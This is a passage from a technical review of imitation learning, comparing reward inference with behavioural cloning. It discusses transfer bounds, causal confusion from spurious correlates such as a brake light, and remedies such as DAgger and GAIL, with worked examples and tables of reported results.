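The learner can also choose among the rewards by watching the demonstrator after a wall blocks the left-hand route. If she turns right, the learner can reject the advantage reward, because under that reward she would have stayed at the wall.

In general, each environment leaves a set of shaping terms undetermined, and two environments together leave only the terms in both sets. Earlier researchers worked out when these shared terms are all constants. If they are, and the learner knows both policies exactly, the recovered reward transfers to any dynamics. But this condition either holds or doesn't, and the two-state example satisfies it for every β above zero, however small.

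Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with a measure of how different the two environments are. The undetermined changes to the reward in each environment form a subspace, a higher-dimensional version of a line or plane through the origin. The *principal angles* between two subspaces measure how far apart they point. The smallest is always zero, because constants belong to both, so the informative one is the next, θ₂. Suppose the two experts share a reward, and each comes within ε̂ of the best possible total under the learned reward. A policy optimised for the learned reward in any new environment then comes within

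ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2))

of the best possible total under the true reward, where η and σ are constants of the problem. When θ₂ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large. In the two-state example, θ₂ shrinks along with β.

With one expert, they can guarantee transfer only to similar dynamics. The bound becomes

ε = (2/η) · max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θ_max) },

where D is the greatest distance between any two rewards the learner considers, and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics. Better demonstrations shrink ε̂, but they do nothing to the term with θ_max. For the commuter, a slightly heavier car might be close enough for a useful guarantee. A new one-way system might not be, no matter how many mornings she had recorded.

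The two-expert bound has very large constants. For the usual entropy bonus, it includes the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ). With five actions and γ = 0.9, that factor alone is 5¹², or about 244 million. This is a worst case, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open when it can be improved. In their experiments, two experts crossed a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, and each provided between a thousand and a million demonstrations. As stronger wind made the two environments more different, the learned reward transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged controls.

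All of these guarantees cover changes in the dynamics. Whether the reward penalises speed near children or near yellow vans is a separate problem.

### Choosing where to watch

A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction, but each demonstration takes up a skilled person's time. A learner could therefore ask for demonstrations in the environments where they would be most informative. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the dynamics for each new demonstration from a fixed set.

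The algorithm first goes through the available environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. Then, for each environment, it calculates how strongly the best policy there would respond to small changes in the reward. An environment scores highly if its best policy is sensitive to aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. The algorithm collects a demonstration in the highest-scoring environment, updates its estimate and repeats the process.

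Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the worst shortfall across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term for aspects of the reward that matter there but that none of the available environments reveals, and only a different set of environments can reduce that term.

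In one experiment, the learner could choose among 100 random mazes that shared three goals of different value. An active learner that skipped the warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator wandered at random in those mazes, which showed that she valued all the other cells equally. The theorem covers the version with the warm-up, which caught up only after about 60 demonstrations.

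These results come from small environments in which the learner can calculate everything exactly. The reward is linear in known features, and the theory assumes an expert whose degree of randomness the learner knows. (An extension allows for errors in that assumption, at the price of a larger bound.)

### Cloning and reward inference side by side

Direct comparisons give mixed results on the advantage of rewards, but surveys still present it as settled. *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hassani, Hallaji and colleagues, 2024), for example, supports it only by citing Arora and Doshi.

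Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, examined whether estimating a reward is worthwhile. Their theory suggested that it isn't when the environment is fixed. They bounded the loss from cloning by a multiple of the clone's error rate, while the best comparable bound for an IRL method contained further error terms. Because typical performance is hard to infer from upper bounds, they also compared cloning with two IRL algorithms on 100 random environments of 50 to 100 states.

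Whether cloning or IRL did better depended on the true reward. When every combination of state and action had its own random reward, cloning did better once there were enough data. IRL did better when only a few combinations carried a reward, or when the reward depended only on the state. The suggested explanation is that dense rewards make an action's immediate payoff matter more than where it leads, so a copying mistake does little lasting damage. Dense rewards also require IRL to estimate many unrelated numbers.

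They then changed the transition probabilities, making 50 variants of each environment. Cloning still did better with dense rewards. With the other two kinds, IRL did better than even a perfect copy of the expert's old policy would have, so more data could not have closed the gap for the clone. The IRL learners had some advantage because they planned with exact knowledge of the new dynamics. The changes were also fairly mild. Each action could still lead to the same states as before, only with different probabilities, so no variant completely blocked the old route.

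Villin and colleagues separated the effect of inferring a reward from that of watching the expert in several environments. They trained each method on 100 demonstrations in environments with 20 states and 5 actions, then tested it on 1,000 unseen dynamics. The table gives the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. In the "uniform" column, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two of the ten training environments. In the "uneven" column, some of the ten environments were much more alike than others.

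| Method | Demonstrations from | Uniform | Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL | one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| RIME (imitation without a transferable reward) | several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL, taking environments in turn | ten environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, active choice without warm-up | chosen from ten | 2.86 | 12.63 |

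With demonstrations from one environment, inferring the reward did slightly worse than copying the policy, even though the IRL learner optimised a new policy for each test environment and the clone used the same policy everywhere. This is what we would expect if the inferred reward still encoded much of the demonstration environment's dynamics.

In the uniform case, most of the improvement came from varied demonstrations. RIME, which learns a single policy meant to work across different dynamics, reduced the shortfall from about 15 to 5, and the IRL methods reduced it to about 3. In the uneven case, variety alone hardly helped. IRL that went through the environments in turn performed about as well as cloning from one environment, and only the active learner did clearly better. For these problems at least, premise 2 holds when the learner sees the right set of environments but fails when it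 sees only one.

Transfer is easier in navigation, where the roads stay the same but the destination changes. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a reward for road segments and turns, learned from 110 million recorded trips on a network of about 200 million states. A table of rewards needs one entry for each state and action, but a table of policies needs that many for every destination, which would make it about 200 million times as large. The engineers could calculate the reward once for the whole network and use a fast route-finding algorithm for each new request.

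The learned reward produced exactly the route the driver took in about 50% of test trips worldwide, compared with 43% for predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties. For mopeds and scooters in a smaller set of cities, the match rate was 56%, compared with 45%. The main comparisons are with hand-set rewards and other IRL methods, so they don't show how a cloned policy would have done. The argument for using a reward here is based on the size of the tables and the speed of the search.

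The reward transferred less well between places. The engineers trained a separate one for each region, and accuracy fell when they applied a region's reward elsewhere. Regional differences in drivers' preferences may explain part of this. But the most accurate model also had an adjustable number for every road segment, 360 million in all. In nine test cities, a neural network with 144,000 parameters matched 46% of driving routes, compared with 43% for the hand-tuned baseline, and adding the segment numbers raised the match rate to 50%. One of these numbers corrected a mistake in Nottingham, where the map marked a road as private because of a gate that nobody ever closes. That correction helps with any trip through the gate, whatever its destination, but not with trips in other cities.

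## How cloned policies come to depend on spurious correlates

A cloned policy predicts the demonstrator's actions from whatever the camera and sensors recorded, much of which had nothing to do with why she acted. Premise 3 is that cloned policies come to depend on such features. The best-known evidence for it comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which begins with a thought experiment about a dashboard light.

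### The brake light

Two neural networks with the same architecture learn to drive by behavioural cloning. Network A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, and network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both networks reach a low training error, but only network B drives well on the road, because network A has learned to brake when the light is on.

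The training error doesn't reveal that network A relies on the brake light. Suppose the camera records ten frames a second and the driver brakes for two seconds at each stop, or 20 frames. The light is off in the first frame, because her foot has only just moved, and on in the other 19. The rule "brake when the light is on" gets those 19 right, misses the first, and brakes for one extra frame at the end. Two mistakes in several hundred frames of driving barely affect the average loss, but the missed frame is the one in which she decided to stop. When network A drives, nothing turns the light on, so it never brakes.

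### Why the recordings don't settle it

De Haan and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. The current observation consists of features X₁ to Xₙ. Some features, such as a pedestrian's position, have arrows to the expert's action A. Features without such an arrow, such as the light, are *nuisance variables*.

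The previous observation and action, together called Z, affect the current features. Z is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things correlate even if neither causes the other. If a pedestrian stepped into the road a moment ago, she is probably still there, so the driver keeps braking. The driver's initial braking also turned on the light, so the light and the continued braking appear together in the recordings.

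Once the policy is in control, its own actions help produce the spurious correlate Z, in this case the brake light. The policy should still brake for a pedestrian, but the light no longer indicates that an expert has just seen one.

Cloning estimates p(A | X), the probability that the expert brakes when the recording shows the brake indicator on. A policy that has to cope with distribution shift needs p(A | do(X)), the probability that she would brake if somebody switched the indicator on, which is an *interventional query*. In the recordings, she might brake in 95% of the frames with the indicator on and 1% of those with it off. If a mechanic switched it on and off at random, she would brake equally often in both cases.

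De Haan and colleagues prove that a model that answers all such queries correctly must have the right arrows from features to action. They assume *faithfulness*, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph implies it.

Statistical analysis of the recordings can fail to identify which features cause the expert's action. A standard test checks whether a feature still helps to predict the action once Z is known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a simple control task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The two real causes of the expert's action shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with it, and a nuisance variable shared 0.654. Given Z, all three fell below 0.03 bits, which would imply that none of them was a cause.

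The test fails because the previous state and action completely determine the car's current position and speed, so observing them adds no information, even though the expert acts on them. This violates faithfulness, and the same thing happens whenever part of the world changes predictably.

### More information, worse behaviour

The telltale sign of causal confusion is that a policy given more information predicts held-out demonstrations at least as well but behaves worse. To look for it, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of policies on MountainCar, on Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and on the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the "confounded" version, the observation included the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn on the screen. In the "original" version, they replaced the extra number with random noise or left the screen unchanged.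 The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

All policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. The original policies approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while the confounded policies needed many more demonstrations or never reached it. In Pong, the confounded policy scored fewer points despite having the lower held-out loss.

The correlate in these experiments was planted deliberately. For a more natural case, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues (2019), who cloned driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received only the current overhead view as input, and another also received the car's recent positions.

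| Policy | Held-out perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity measures how badly a policy predicts the demonstrator's actions, so lower is better. Under the usual definition it can't be below one, so these figures are probably its logarithm. The policy with history predicted the demonstrator's actions better but drove little more than half as far, with about twice as many interventions and collisions.

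De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings, and the result matches their prediction. However, the spreads for interventions and collisions are wide, and Wang and colleagues did not attribute the result to causal confusion. A policy that sees its own history also receives more unusual inputs once it starts driving unusually, which could explain some of the poor performance even if the policy does not rely on past actions. The tests with the planted action are more convincing because they isolate one input.

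### Lights, histories and bowls

The brake light is a visible effect of the driver's action, but a history of observations can reveal past actions even without such an indicator. A few successive positions show that the car is slowing down, and a driver who was braking a tenth of a second ago is usually still braking. A policy that exploits this tends to repeat its own previous action, which researchers call *latching* or the copycat problem. Once the policy is driving, neither the light nor the history is a reliable guide to what the expert would do, because both now reflect the policy's own actions.

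Objects that appear together in a scene cause a different problem. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) describe a robot arm that learns to pick up a coffee cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands just to the left of the cup, so "go to the cup" and "go to the right of the bowl" describe the same movement. The correlation holds however the robot moves, until someone removes the bowl. The crossing guard's yellow van is a correlate of this kind.

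Causal confusion also differs from overfitting. An overfitted policy has memorised chance details of particular recordings, so it does worse on new recordings from the same source. The van appears in the new recordings too, so even ten thousand more mornings of recording wouldn't help. More data can help with the brake light, because every stop adds a frame in which the driver brakes while the light is still off. That may be why some of the confounded policies caught up when they had enough demonstrations.

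Compounding error, in which small mistakes lead a policy into increasingly unfamiliar states, is harder to separate from causal confusion because both appear when the policy acts. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) reports an experiment that helps separate them. A simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze in a wind that the learner can't observe. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. If an eastward gust swings the compass east and makes the expert turn right, the learner can mistake the compass reading for the reason to turn. The wind pattern changes at test time.

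A second set of mazes uses a humanoid robot, hidden tremors and a vibration sensor. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which each policy reached the goal, with and without the misleading sensor. IQ-Learn is an inverse soft-Q method like the one Li and colleagues related to supervised fine-tuning.

| Maze | Expert | Cloning, with sensor | Cloning, without | IQ-Learn, with sensor | IQ-Learn, without |
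|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 0.0 | 84.3 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

With the compass, the cloned ant policy fails in both mazes. Without it, the policy does fairly well in the medium maze but worse in the large one, where it follows the expert's route at first and then drifts off as its errors compound with distance.

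Tagor and colleagues also ran three other methods, including IQ-Learn, with and without the compass. The two versions earned similar returns under the original wind, even though the policies chose their own actions and could have drifted, and a gap appeared only when the wind changed.

The versions without the sensor also saw a short window of past states and actions, so the comparison does not fully isolate the sensor's effect. The humanoid results are also less dramatic. In the large humanoid maze, even the expert rarely succeeds, and the two cloned policies differ by no more than the margin of error. But the ant results show a total failure that no test under the training conditions would have revealed, and switching from cloning to IQ-Learn did not prevent it.

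### What each remedy has to be given

Since the recordings may not show which features matter, the remedies need some other source of information.

De Haan and colleagues use trial runs to find which features cause the expert's actions. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, and a single network learns a policy for every set. During training, it receives each observation with a random selection of features blanked out, plus a list of the ones that remain. The algorithm then chooses a set, runs its policy for an episode and records the total reward. A linear regression on these totals estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the reward, and the algorithm tries sets with higher estimated rewards more often.

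This method found the true causes within tens of episodes on MountainCar and Hopper. On Pong and UpNDown, it performed as well as a policy trained on frames without the added symbol. A variant queries the expert for actions in the states where the candidate policies disagree most. This variant improved performance on MountainCar and Hopper but was ineffective on the Atari games.

The method needs observations that divide into meaningful features. For the Atari games, another network first compressed each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, which ideally represent separate things such as the ball and the paddles. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs, the score fell from −137 to −145 after 30 trial episodes and from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries.

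Trial runs also require the total reward for each episode, whereas cloning was supposed to work without information about the true reward. The correlation must also fail in some of the runs. If the van is there whenever children cross, a policy that responds to the van gets as much reward as one that responds to the children.

In CIVIL, a method by Dai and colleagues, the human teacher attaches markers to the objects that matter and says what she is doing as she demonstrates a task. The algorithm uses the markers and words to filter the camera images and extract a small set of features for the policy. Once trained, the robot needs neither the markers nor the words. In simulation and on a real arm, CIVIL succeeded more often than methods that infer the relevant features without this guidance, especially in unfamiliar situations. Users also got better results with CIVIL for the same amount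 of teaching time.

This seems well suited to a cup on a kitchen counter. A commuter would find it much harder to mark everything that affects her driving, and the filter might remove anything she forgot to mark.

If the causal graph is known, an algorithm can choose the features without trial runs or markers. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim developed this approach in 2020, and Tagor and colleagues extend it to long tasks. They use a rule called the *sequential π-backdoor criterion*, which selects, for each action, a set of observed variables that blocks every non-causal path between the action and the final outcome. In the maze's graph, the wind and the robot's orientation both influence the compass, but the compass influences nothing. The rule excludes the compass because using it would open a misleading path between the wind and the expert's action.

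The exact calculation becomes impractical for episodes of a thousand steps or more. Tagor and colleagues do it for a short window and reuse the result. They prove this is valid if influences reach back only a few steps and the causal structure stays the same over time. They could write down the causal graph because they had designed the mazes, but it is less clear who could supply one for camera images of a street.

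*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) addresses cases where the expert responds to a variable the learner can't see. Its method, CausIL, needs two imperfect indicators of that variable, or *proxies*: a noisy measurement and the previous observed state.

Suppose the commuter brakes early when the road is icy. The logs contain her speed and an unreliable slip warning, but no record of the ice. Take all the moments when she approaches the crossing at 30 miles an hour. When she had been doing 30 a moment earlier, the warning was on 26% of the time and she braked early 20% of the time. When she had been doing 40, the figures were 74% and 80%. If only the ice connects the warning with her braking, both pairs of figures lie on the line

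early braking = 1.25 × warning − 0.125.

Across the whole log, at all speeds, the warning was on 34% of the time. At 34%, the line gives 30%, which is how often she would brake early if someone set her speed to 30 regardless of the ice.

When there are more categories, CausIL does the same calculation with matrices, then chooses the most common action for each state. In this example, its policy would never brake early at 30 miles an hour, even with the warning on. Recalibrating the warning light therefore can't change when it brakes, but the policy also ignores the light on mornings when the warning is correct. The policy stays the same only if ice remains about as common as before.

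Bo and Ghassami tested CausIL on hourly records from intensive care. They simulated the treatment decisions because the dataset doesn't include real ones. CausIL matched the simulated decisions more closely than cloning did when the error in a blood measurement changed between training and testing.

Hidden disturbances can also affect the recorded actions, as when gusts of wind push both a car and its steering. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) deals with these by using older history as an *instrument*, a variable that helps predict the current situation but is independent of the current disturbance. If gusts at least k steps apart are independent, the history up to k steps ago contains no information about the current gust. The learner then looks for a policy whose errors average zero given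 that older history. The method requires a known upper bound on k and noise that is simply added to the intended action. The longer the gusts last, the less the usable history helps predict the current situation.

### Robot policies with memory

Many recent robot policies are *diffusion policies*, which start with random noise and refine it step by step into a short sequence of actions. Most robot policies still take only the latest frame or two as input. *BPP* (2026), a study of how robots can use memory, attributes this to the frequent finding that longer histories make policies worse.

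In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether cloned policies copy their past actions. They trained a small network to predict each action from the one before, both in the demonstrations and in the policy's own runs. They then divided the prediction error for the demonstrations by the error for the policy, so a ratio above one means the policy's actions are more predictable than the expert's. On three simulated tasks, older policies trained by regression had ratios above one, as expected if they copy past actions. Diffusion policies had ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.1, meaning their actions were much less predictable than the expert's.

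Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies make too little use of past actions. They therefore train the policies to reconstruct past actions as well as predict future ones, though this seems likely to make network A worse. On four real tasks that require memory, such as transferring exactly two scoops, policies trained this way had an average success rate of 70%, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies with history but without the extra training almost always failed on three of the four tasks.

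The ratio alone doesn't show that ignoring the past caused the failures. A policy that is already failing may act erratically, and erratic actions are hard to predict from one another whatever caused the failure. *BPP* also finds that reconstructing past actions helps only under certain task conditions, and points out that long histories contain irrelevant patterns besides past actions.

Some of the harm from history may come from small datasets and unsuitable architectures. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 policies, some with up to 80 frames of history in simulation. Longer histories did no harm on a simple lifting task. On two harder tasks, they lowered performance when the policy had half the usual number of demonstrations, but the drop shrank with more data. One common network architecture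 often failed completely with long histories, while another performed well on many tasks.

Two other tasks required the robot to move a block to the centre and then return it to where it started. When policies with long histories failed, they usually had not moved the block properly. Those that did return it generally remembered the right place. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the policies overfit and then drifted into unfamiliar states. They note that nobody has rigorously established how much causal confusion explains such failures in diffusion policies.

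So worse performance when a policy is given history is not enough to diagnose causal confusion, and at least in these tasks, more data reduces that harm. The experiments don't show whether more data also helps when the surroundings change, because they vary the amount of history rather than breaking a correlation in the scene.

### A million episodes and a can of coke

A large dataset does not necessarily prevent a policy from relying on spurious correlations in the scene. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot demonstrations from many laboratories, contains over a million episodes. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently reached for a can of coke instead. The spoon and coke tasks come from different parts of the dataset. When each part has its own surroundings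 and tasks, a policy can often guess the task from the surroundings and ignore the instruction.

Xing and colleagues measure this kind of correlation by how much an irrelevant factor, such as camera angle, reveals about a relevant one, such as the target object. If a dataset has two equally large parts with no angles or objects in common, and the factors are independent within each part, the measure is

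Ī = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety, in bits, of angles and objects within the two parts. With one angle and one object in each part, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the angle reveals the object exactly. With four equally common angles and four equally common objects in each part, C is 8 and Ī falls to one third. Adding more episodes with the same angles and objects leaves it unchanged.

They then fine-tuned π₀, a large policy pretrained on robot data, on a real arm. In the training data, one object always appeared from one camera angle and a second object from another. When they swapped the angles, π₀ succeeded only 20% of the time and often went for the wrong object. After they added demonstrations of a third object from both angles, the policy stopped making this mistake and its success rate on the swapped combinations rose to 75%, even though the new data didn't include those combinations.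 Adding artificially generated views from the other camera instead raised the success rate from 20% to 55%.

More variety in the training data can also make a policy more dependent on a spurious correlate. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. MiniVLA, a smaller policy, then failed on every new combination of angle and task, because the angle now predicted the task more reliably.

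These experiments were small and controlled. Xing and colleagues did not identify which correlations the policies trained on Open X-Embodiment rely on, or test their remedies on the full dataset. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) takes another approach, which changes neither the data nor the trained policy. It compares the policy's action probabilities for the original image with those for a copy in which the relevant object is masked, and uses the difference to direct the policy towards that object. As with CIVIL's markers, the object must be identified first.

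Premise 3 therefore holds for many cloned policies, but how much they depend on spurious correlates varies with the data and the architecture. A larger dataset solves the yellow van problem only if it includes mornings when the children cross without the van, or when the van is parked there and nobody crosses.

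## Whether the reward or the interaction removes the confusion

Unlike behavioural cloning, most IRL methods represent a goal and let the learner act and see the results. Some cloned policies repeat their own last action, which is called latching. If an IRL method avoids latching, either feature could be the reason. Some methods have only one of the two features, which makes it possible to separate their effects.

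### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Suppose the commuter can take a north bridge or a south bridge, and she listens to the traffic report before choosing. The recordings don't include the radio. In them, she takes the north road only when the north bridge is clear. A clone without a radio picks a road at random. If it picks north, it treats being on the north road as evidence that the bridge is clear, so when the bridge is blocked, it joins the queue and stays there.

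Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a self-delusion. The commuter's choice was evidence about the traffic because she had heard the report, but the clone's choice is an intervention made without that knowledge. The clone can therefore learn about the traffic only from what happens afterwards.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues study the problem in the *causal bandit*, a game they adapted from Ortega and colleagues. A player faces five levers (arms), one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one. Suppose she pulls it 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. Each pull produces positive or negative feedback, which is wrong 30% of the time. The learner knows how experts behave and how reliable the feedback is, but not which arm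 is correct in this episode.

It starts by pulling arm 1 at random and gets negative feedback. How likely is it now that arm 1 is correct? Write c for the correct arm, aᵢ for the pulls so far and oᵢ for the feedback. A learner that treats its own pulls as the expert's calculates

p_off(c | history) ∝ p(c) · Πᵢ π_E(aᵢ | c) · P(oᵢ | aᵢ, c),

where π_E is the expert's policy. This is the *off-policy* posterior, because it assumes that somebody else's policy produced the actions. The *on-policy* posterior leaves out the expert's policy:

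p_on(c | history) ∝ p(c) · Πᵢ P(oᵢ | aᵢ, c).

All five arms are equally likely at the start, so p(c) cancels. If arm 1 is correct, the expert would pull it with probability 0.9, and the feedback would be negative with probability 0.3. The product is 0.27. If one of the other arms is correct, the expert would pull arm 1 with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025, and the feedback would be negative with probability 0.7, giving 0.0175. There are four such arms, so the off-policy learner's probability for arm 1 is

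0.27 / (0.27 + 4 × 0.0175) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

The on-policy learner uses only the feedback:

0.3 / (0.3 + 4 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 3.1 ≈ 0.10.

Before the pull, both learners gave arm 1 a probability of 0.2 of being correct. The negative result lowered the on-policy learner's estimate, as it should, but almost quadrupled the off-policy learner's. If each then acts as the expert would, given its beliefs, the off-policy learner pulls arm 1 again with probability 0.72 and the on-policy learner with probability 0.11. If a second pull of arm 1 also gives a negative result, the off-policy learner's probability that arm 1 is correct rises to 0.98.

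More demonstrations can't fix this confusion. A cloned policy with memory learns to predict the expert's next action from the history, and in the demonstrations the expert took the earlier actions in that history. As its predictions improve, the policy gets closer to the off-policy learner.

Neither learner infers a reward, and both have the same information about the expert. They differ only in whether they treat their own pulls as evidence.

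### A sharp boundary

Swamy and colleagues ran both learners for 2,000 pulls under many combinations of expert error and feedback error. The on-policy learner matched the expert at every feedback error rate except 50%, where the feedback carries no information. The off-policy learner matched the expert under only some settings, and a small change in either error rate could turn success into failure. Where it failed, it tended to repeat its first random choice indefinitely, a choice that is right one time in five.

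The formula roughly explains the boundary. For the off-policy learner, each pull of arm 1 multiplies the odds of arm 1 against any other arm by 0.9/0.025 = 36. Negative feedback multiplies them by 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so a failed pull still raises the odds by a factor of about 15. A failed pull would lower the odds only if the feedback were wrong less than once in 37 pulls.

A less accurate expert makes this easier. If she picks the wrong arm half the time, the factor of 36 falls to 4, and a failure lowers the odds as long as the feedback is wrong less than one time in five. Swamy and colleagues also found that the off-policy learner succeeded over a wider range of feedback errors when the expert made more mistakes. They explain that her behaviour is then closer to the learner's early guessing.

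Ortega and colleagues show three individual runs for each of two learners. Their expert pulled the best of five arms 60% of the time. The best arm gave a reward 75% of the time, and the others 25%. Over 20 rounds, the learner that counted its own actions as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs, pulling the same wrong arm 19 times in one of them. The learner that didn't count its own actions as evidence was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of each run.

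Ortega and colleagues also explain why a learner can't acquire the on-policy behaviour from recordings alone. If a recorded expert pulled arm 4 first but the learner picks arm 1 in training, the recording doesn't contain the feedback for arm 1 or what the expert would have done next. Switching to a recording that starts with arm 1 doesn't help, because arm 1 was probably the correct arm in that recording. They describe learning such a policy from recordings alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about what the expert knew. The problem is negligible when the observations soon reveal the hidden information, as a dashboard traffic display would for the bridges.

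### Asking the expert again

DAgger provides the missing labels by having the learner act and the expert label the states it reaches. After the learner pulls arm 1 at random and receives negative feedback, the expert, who knows the correct arm, labels the next pull. Over many episodes that start this way, her labels would name arm 1 only 11% of the time, and the on-policy learner would pull it equally often.

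The same thing happens with the brake light. The cloned network never brakes, so the light stays off all the way to the crossing, and the expert labels each of those frames "brake". In a recorded stop, only one frame out of 20 has the light off and the label "brake", so one failed stop can yield as many counterexamples as 20 recorded ones.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* for a more general reason, which is that a cloned policy's errors compound. A cloned policy with an error rate of ε on the expert's states can incur an extra cost of up to T²ε over T steps. They prove that a policy with an error rate of ε on the states it reaches itself incurs an extra cost of at most uTε, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With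 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in 10,000 and u = 3, the first bound is 100 and the second is 0.3. Given enough rounds and data, DAgger comes within a constant of the second bound.

None of this involves a reward. The learner fits a policy to the expert's actions by supervised learning, as in cloning.

Swamy and colleagues compared DAgger with cloning on two simulated running tasks. In one, a robot called HalfCheetah had to run at a target speed that changed between episodes. The expert knew the target speed, but the learner could see only whether the robot was currently above or below it. In the other, the learner controlled a four-legged ant and found out the target speed after 200 steps. They trained two policies with each method, one on the current state and one on the last five steps.

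Including the history sharply lowered the cloned policies' average reward, although in principle it should help the learner work out the target. It did not cause as sharp a drop with DAgger, and the DAgger policies with history eventually predicted the expert's actions better than those without it.

DAgger also had much more labelled data than cloning. On HalfCheetah, both methods started with 25 demonstrations, and DAgger then collected 20 more labelled runs in each of nine rounds, for a total of 205. The extra data could explain some of DAgger's advantage. It less easily explains why history hurt cloning but not DAgger, although more data also reduced the harm from history in robot experiments with long histories.

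### A reward that disappears

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) lets the learner practise without further input from the expert. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why an imitator should learn a reward, since the reward does not directly tell it how to act. They proved that if IRL can choose any reward without a penalty, optimising that reward gives a policy that encounters each state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does. IRL achieves this by adjusting the reward until the frequencies match.

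GAIL tries to match the frequencies directly, using a discriminator like the one in adversarial IRL. *Imitation Learning* (2021), a survey, gives the objective as

min over π, max over D of E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))],

where the averages are over the learner's behaviour and the expert's, and D(s, a) is the discriminator's estimate that a state and action came from the learner. The policy treats log D as a cost and also gets a bonus for varied behaviour. If the learner does something twice as often as the expert, the best estimate is 2/3 and the cost is −0.41. If it does something half as often, the estimate is 1/3 and the cost is −1.10. The lower cost encourages the learner to do more of what it has been neglecting.

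This scheme would heavily penalize driving through a crossing without braking, because the expert never does it. To reduce the penalty, the policy has to start braking while the light is off.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), another survey, points out that the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere when the policy matches the expert. GAIL uses a reward as a training signal, but if training succeeds completely, the final discriminator therefore gives every action the same reward.

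De Haan and colleagues tested GAIL and DAgger on the benchmarks to which they had added the expert's previous action. On Hopper, GAIL did as well as their own method, which uses trial runs, but it needed about 1,500 episodes while theirs needed tens. GAIL's learning curves with and without the added action did not differ significantly, so they conclude that causal confusion is not an issue for GAIL.

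GAIL never scored above chance on the Atari games. This may have little to do with causal confusion, because if a method fails to learn a game, we can't tell whether a misleading symbol would have confused it. De Haan and colleagues left GAIL out of the MountainCar tests because standard versions of GAIL don't handle discrete actions, and Atari games have discrete actions too. Hopper is therefore the only informative test of GAIL here.

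DAgger overcame the confusion but needed many more expert queries than de Haan and colleagues' method of targeted queries. It took hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. Their method uses the expert only to help choose between policies it has already trained, while DAgger has to collect enough new examples to outweigh the misleading ones.

### Is it a causal problem at all?

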